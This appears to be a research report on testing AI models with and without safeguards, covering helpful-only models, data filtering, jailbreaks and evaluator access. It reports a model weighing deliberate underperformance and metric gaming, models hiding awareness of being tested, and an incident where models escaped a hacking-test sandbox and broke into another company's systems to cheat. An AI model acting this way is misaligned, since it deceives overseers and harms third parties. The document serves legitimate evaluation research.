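An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for sandbagging, which covered signs that the tested model had refused, given deliberately wrong answers, made little effort, or considered doing any of these. It also gave a general score for anything unusual or worrying. A researcher then reviewed the nine cases with a sandbagging score above 1 or a general score above 3.

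In two of the nine cases, the task was to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. The helpful-only model wrote in its reasoning that, for safety reasons, it would not try too hard to evade the screening. Anthropic could not tell whether holding back made the answers worse, because better evasion can make the fragments harder to assemble, and models sometimes accept weaker evasion for that reason alone. In six other cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then decided to make a serious attempt. In the ninth, it considered an unfair way to improve a program's measured speed and decided against it.

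The eight cases of hesitation are about 0.5% of the 1,700 helpful-only transcripts. The low cutoff for human review makes it less likely that the researcher missed a case the grader had noticed. But the grader could judge only the transcript, so if a model held back without writing that it was doing so, its answer might look like a lack of ability. The same system card reports that Mythos 5 often recognizes that it is being tested or graded without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influences it.

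In at least one transcript, the helpful-only model justified helping partly on the grounds that the request looked like a safety evaluation. It might therefore have been less willing to help with the same request in ordinary use.

Anthropic concludes that the hesitation probably had no significant effect on its results, for three reasons:

1. The model did not appear to act on its doubts by refusing or doing materially worse work.
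2. It usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers, so experts working with it would have noticed any hesitation and could have pushed past it.
3. Several of the most important tests, such as the rice exercise, used harmless tasks that should not cause such doubts.

The first reason is plausible, but it rests on reading the transcripts rather than comparing scores with and without the hesitation. The second is more convincing for the human-run tests than for the automated ones, where nobody could ask the model to try again. The third is sound for the tests it covers, but those tests are proxies, and there are gaps in the argument from their results to actual weapons.

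A small underestimate would not have changed Anthropic's decision about known biological weapons, because the company already treated the model as having crossed that threshold. The judgment about novel weapons was much closer, and some of the evidence came from the helpful-only version.

Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only model with the final Mythos 5. The helpful-only model came from an earlier point in training, so it might have been less capable for reasons unrelated to the removal of refusals. Anthropic could have checked this safely by giving both models the RNA and viral-shell tasks, which usually did not provoke refusals. Similar scores would have been good evidence that the helpful-only model was a fair substitute, at least for that kind of work.

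Anthropic compared the two versions' behavior, but not their skill, in about 1,450 simulated investigations of each. Like Mythos 5, the helpful-only version very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how consistently its actions matched its views. It would say that an AI shouldn't help with misuse, and then help anyway. This is some evidence that the training changed what the model did more than what it considered right, which would explain why it still hesitated.

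### When the training data was filtered

Developers can also leave hazardous text out of a model's training data. Switching off the classifiers and removing the refusals then shows what the finished model can do, but doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. To measure how much capability the filtering removed, a researcher has to train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered data.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares matched pairs of models trained at Anthropic with and without data filtering. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Performance on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the model trained on the full data knew so little about the subject that the result is a poor guide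 to how filtering would affect stronger models.

Filtering had a larger effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments from the training text, not just whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on the full data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

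OpenAI took a milder approach with gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text from its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues gave the same training against refusals to gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had the full biology datasets and about the same general ability. The two models then scored about equally well on biology, so the filtering had no visible effect. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because half of a large dataset may still teach a model most of what the whole would. The models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect.

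Knowledge that a model never learned is much harder to bring out than knowledge it refuses to share. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on a further 300 million tokens of text about the missing biology, but the models still knew less about it than one trained on the full data from the start. By contrast, when Proud and Fram removed programming skill from a finished model by editing a single layer, retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five runs.

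For a model trained on filtered data, the safeguard gap includes the effect of refusals and classifiers but not of the missing data. An attacker may still be able to supply the missing information. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up against further training combined with a passage containing the answer. A test of such a model should therefore give it access to web search or reference documents.

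Outsiders often can't tell whether filtering affected a score. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. If a model from one of these developers does badly on a biology test after its refusal training is removed, the relevant material may have been filtered out of its training data, removing the refusal training may have reduced its skill, or it may have been weak at biology anyway.

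A newer training method could provide the missing comparison by letting evaluators test the same model with and without hazardous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, which directs what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate part of its weights that developers can later switch off. With that part off, the model's abilities closely match those of a model trained on filtered data, and developers need only one training run. Anthropic says it has not tried GRAM at the scale of leading models or used it in any Claude model. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, so they don't show how the method would change scores on real tasks.

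## Whether to test filtered or unfiltered models

A developer can run a dangerous-capability evaluation on the filtered model that it sells, on an unfiltered version that few people can use, or on both. The argument for testing the unfiltered version has three premises:

1. Some people will be able to use the model without its filters.
2. A score from the filtered model doesn't show what those people could do.
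3. Anyone who decides which safeguards the model needs has to know that.

### Why developers test without filters

Even strong filters can fail. According to Anthropic, specialists at UK AISI took only a few hours to find a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite nearly the same filters. But in a public contest against similar filters on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced only two successful jailbreaks, each on a fairly simple task.

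Some people can use a model without some or all of its safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak. Anthropic lifts the hacking filters for partners who use Mythos 5 for cyberdefense. A thief who copied the weights could run them without the classifiers and train away the refusals. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biology skills, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this. Ordinary customers have sometimes been able to remove safeguards too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues noted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that Google let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they liked, which made it trivial to remove its safeguards.

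The same filtered score can come from very different models. Suppose that models A and B each solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with their filters on. With the filters off, A solves 80% and B solves 20%. If an attacker gets past the filters on a share *p* of the tasks, the attacker can expect a success rate of

*pU* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *U* is the unfiltered score and *F* is the filtered one.

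| | Attacker gets past the filters on 5% of tasks | On 50% | On all tasks (stolen weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13.5% | 45% | 80% |
| Model B | 10.5% | 15% | 20% |

The formula may overstate an attacker's success, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. But it also assumes that the attacker tries each task only once, and a persistent attacker would do better.

Even testing the filters requires knowing what a model could do without them. Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking filters with tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that it could attribute failures to the filters rather than to a lack of skill. An automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks using Opus 4.7 with its standard filters, 57% using Opus 4.8 and 5% using Fable 5.

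Developers' own safety policies also depend on unfiltered ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it reviewed used capability thresholds. As a model approaches a threshold, the policies call for better protection of its weights and for safeguards on its use. Using a filtered score to judge how close a model is to a threshold would be circular, because an effective filter would keep the score below the threshold, and the policy would then no longer call for the filter.

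Anthropic gives two reasons for testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with the safeguards off. It considers the underlying model's capability most relevant to its risk assessment, and the partners who use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity get it without safeguards. Both are good reasons, but an unfiltered score measures only how much harm the model could help cause if the filters fail. A developer who set the strictness of the filters by that score alone would ignore how rarely they fail, and might block far more harmless work than the risk justifies.

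### The risks of keeping an unfiltered model

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may increase its security risk by making a helpful-only model just for testing, and they recommend restricting access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who studies the filters could also leak ways around them.

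Misuse by people with permission to use a helpful-only model is probably a bigger concern than theft. Anyone able to steal a leading model's weights could probably also remove its refusals, as outsiders do with open-weight models, so a thief would gain little from a helpful-only copy. An evaluator who can only send requests would gain much more, because they can't retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and logging what they do.

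In a hacking test, the model may also attack systems outside the test. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The incident shows that evaluators need much stronger isolation for hacking tests, whether or not the model is filtered. It isn't evidence that unfiltered testing is more dangerous, because CSIS doesn't say which filters were active.

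The cost depends partly on whether the developer already has a use for a helpful-only model. Anthropic already uses one, a version of Opus 4.7, as the basis for its automated attacker. Other developers would have to pay for the extra training. Charnock and colleagues add that giving outsiders more access takes staff time, and that staff with the right security experience may be too busy to help.

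### Why the filtered model matters too

Most people who try to misuse a model won't have UK AISI's skills. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, and tried 30 public jailbreaks. The model complied with none of the requests. This result is a better guide than Mythos 5's score to the danger from an attacker who copies a jailbreak from the internet. If developers published only unfiltered scores, a product with excellent filters would look as dangerous as one with none.

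A benchmark run with plain requests can't measure how much harm attackers could do with a filtered model, because they will reword their requests, try again and split up tasks. Bowen and colleagues point out that even a determined attack on the filters gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, since nobody can try every jailbreak. Evaluators should therefore report how long the testers spent trying to break the filters and what methods they used.

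Buyers have a simpler reason to test the filtered model: they will be using it. An unfiltered score would have been little help to a hospital that wanted Fable 5 to diagnose rare diseases, because the filters blocked almost every such case in Okonkwo and colleagues' test. A model's behavior can also differ from one service to another. Anthropic found that in long test conversations about child safety, Fable 5 responded appropriately 88% of the time through the API and 96% with the standing instructions used in the company's own app.

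A developer's published refusal rate may be of little use to a buyer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless API requests on sensitive subjects. The company ran this test with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, so a request that Opus 4.8 answered presumably didn't count as refused. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a buyer would get Opus 4.8, the weaker model, instead of Fable 5.

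Anyone with an account can repeat a test of the filtered model, while outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for an unfiltered score. But a filtered result goes out of date when the developer changes the filters, as happened with Fable 5 within weeks. CSIS advises government agencies that buy models to require recurring evaluations and a new assessment after any material change in performance. Changing the filters can cause such a change even if the weights stay the same.

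### A proposal to publish both results

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers report test results from before and after adding safeguards. They argue that some decisions need both sets of results.

| | Model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests | Model with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without safeguards lacks dangerous skills** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards for future models |
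| **Model without safeguards has dangerous skills** | May be safe to offer through an API if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

*Adapted from Bowen and colleagues.*

At the time, few companies published results for both filtered and unfiltered models. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often those models refused. Labels could also be misleading. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

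The paper includes a case study of four models, all now long out of date. Bowen and colleagues had no unfiltered versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which models rarely refuse to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. An AI grader then judged whether each model had complied.

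| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Approximate figures from Bowen and colleagues.*

The researchers set limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance to show how the results might guide decisions. GPT-4o exceeded both, so it would have needed stronger safeguards before any release. o1 exceeded only the knowledge limit, so it might have been safe to offer through an API. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their later summary, calls the limits arbitrary. With a knowledge limit of 80%, which the paper also considers, none of the four models would count as dangerous.

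The samples were also too small to classify every model with confidence. A score of 55% on 400 questions has a 95% interval of about 50% to 60%, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to the knowledge limit. A compliance rate of 13% on 39 requests has an interval of about 6% to 27%, which includes the compliance limit. The study doesn't measure a safeguard gap, because it didn't run any task both with and without safeguards.

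Bowen and colleagues also discuss the objection that one result can be enough, since a model that can't do anything dangerous without its filters doesn't need them to be released safely. They reply that testing its refusals would still show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a later, more dangerous model. This is a good reason to run the test, but not to delay the release. The objection matters less for today's leading models, since Anthropic and OpenAI now treat theirs as having some dangerous capabilities.

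Anthropic's June 2026 system card meets the proposal only partway, since it gives no filtered scores for hacking.

### What rules and standards ask for

The EU has the most detailed requirements, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code agree to do the following:

- Before release, they give internal and outside evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists".
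- After release, they give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safety measures.
- They give evaluation teams the resources to find and fix refusals that could artificially lower a capability estimate.
- They report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have fully brought out the model's abilities.

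The words "if it exists" seem to let a developer avoid the access requirement by never making a helpful-only model. But the Code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at bringing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are concerned about. If those attackers might steal the weights and remove the refusals, the developer would probably have to remove them in its tests too. The public may see little of the comparison, because companies only have to publish a summary of their reports and can leave out sensitive details.

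The European Commission says that this part of the Code concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that even those companies may comply with the law in other ways. It says the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding access to a model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. At a minimum, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released model, and which safeguards were active. For full credit, it must also describe how hard it tried to get around the safeguards. If refusals affected the results, it should say by how much, for example by reporting how many items the model refused.

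McCaslin and colleagues think developers should ideally test both with and without safeguards, partly because the training that removes refusals can lower a model's scores. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

The standard covers how developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer that tests only a version other than the one it releases can get full credit for a brief, informal estimate of how much the two differ in capability. Anthropic's untested expectation that the helpful-only Mythos 5 was about as capable as the final model would probably qualify.

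According to CSIS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers in its guidelines how much a model increases risk beyond that of the tools an attacker already has. This increase depends on the attacker, because an ordinary customer gains only what the filtered product provides, while someone who steals the model gains everything the unfiltered version can do. An evaluator who follows this approach would therefore need to test both versions.

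Developers' frameworks differ on which versions of a model to test. Under Anthropic's framework, outside evaluators can test a version with refusal training, one without it, or both. OpenAI's framework no longer calls for a pair of risk ratings, one before safety mitigations and one after.

### What outside evaluators received

METR and UK AISI both had access to Mythos 5 before its release, and UK AISI also tested Fable 5's filters.

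| Evaluator | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| METR | A pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5, through an API | To test whether it could automate AI research |
| UK AISI | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 | To test its hacking skills and ability to work independently |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with the final hacking filters | To try to break the filters |

*Based on Anthropic's June 2026 system card.*

Anthropic doesn't say whether the versions of Mythos 5 that METR and UK AISI tested still had refusal training. If they did, some of the recorded failures might have been refusals.

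METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from Anthropic. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

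UK AISI published no score for Fable 5 on the same network, although it had access to both models and could in principle have measured the effect of the safeguards independently. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

Evaluators often have little time as well. The European Commission's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI described its results on Fable 5's filters as interim findings from a "compressed testing window". With longer tests, however, the developer may change the model before release, and the evaluators will then have tested a different version.

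Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the Code:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the outputs | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal activity and train it on new data | State of the art |
| White-box | Also see and change all of the internal activity | More innovative methods |

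They class testing a helpful-only model, or a model with its classifiers off, as black-box access, so a developer can provide an unfiltered model without revealing how it works. With grey-box access, evaluators could also see how the classifiers responded to each request, which would show them which failures were blocks. They could also remove the refusals themselves and check whether the developer's helpful-only version was weaker than it should be.

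Outsiders without pre-release access have to test the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that, besides the filters, these testers face caps on the number of requests, which can leave too few results for reliable statistics.

### Which test fits which decision

Whether to test the filtered or unfiltered model depends on what the score is for. Before approving a release, the developer needs to test both to learn what the filters block and how reliably they block it. If customers get different sets of filters, as Mythos 5's partners do, the developer should test each set. A buyer usually needs to test only the filtered model. Evaluators tracking progress over time should always test unfiltered models, because a change in the filters could otherwise look like a change in ability.

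| Decision | Version to test | Scoring rule | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting safeguards | Unfiltered, with classifiers off and refusals removed | Count any remaining refusals as failures and present the score as a minimum | How the developer removed the refusals, how many remain, and how this version compares with the final model on harmless tasks |
| Approving a release | Unfiltered, and the exact version for release | Use the same tasks for both. For the release version, use fallback scoring if another model takes over after a block, and failure scoring if not | Both scores, the block rate, and the time and methods testers used to attack the filters |
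| Buying a model | Filtered, in the buyer's own harness and with the buyer's settings | Fallback scoring if the buyer will use a fallback model, and failure scoring if not | Block rate for each type of task, the share of tasks that the fallback model handled, and the test date |
| Tracking progress | Unfiltered versions of every model | Share of the same tasks solved each time, or the worst-case range if only filtered models are available | Harness, test date, block rate, accuracy on answered tasks, and any changes to the filters |
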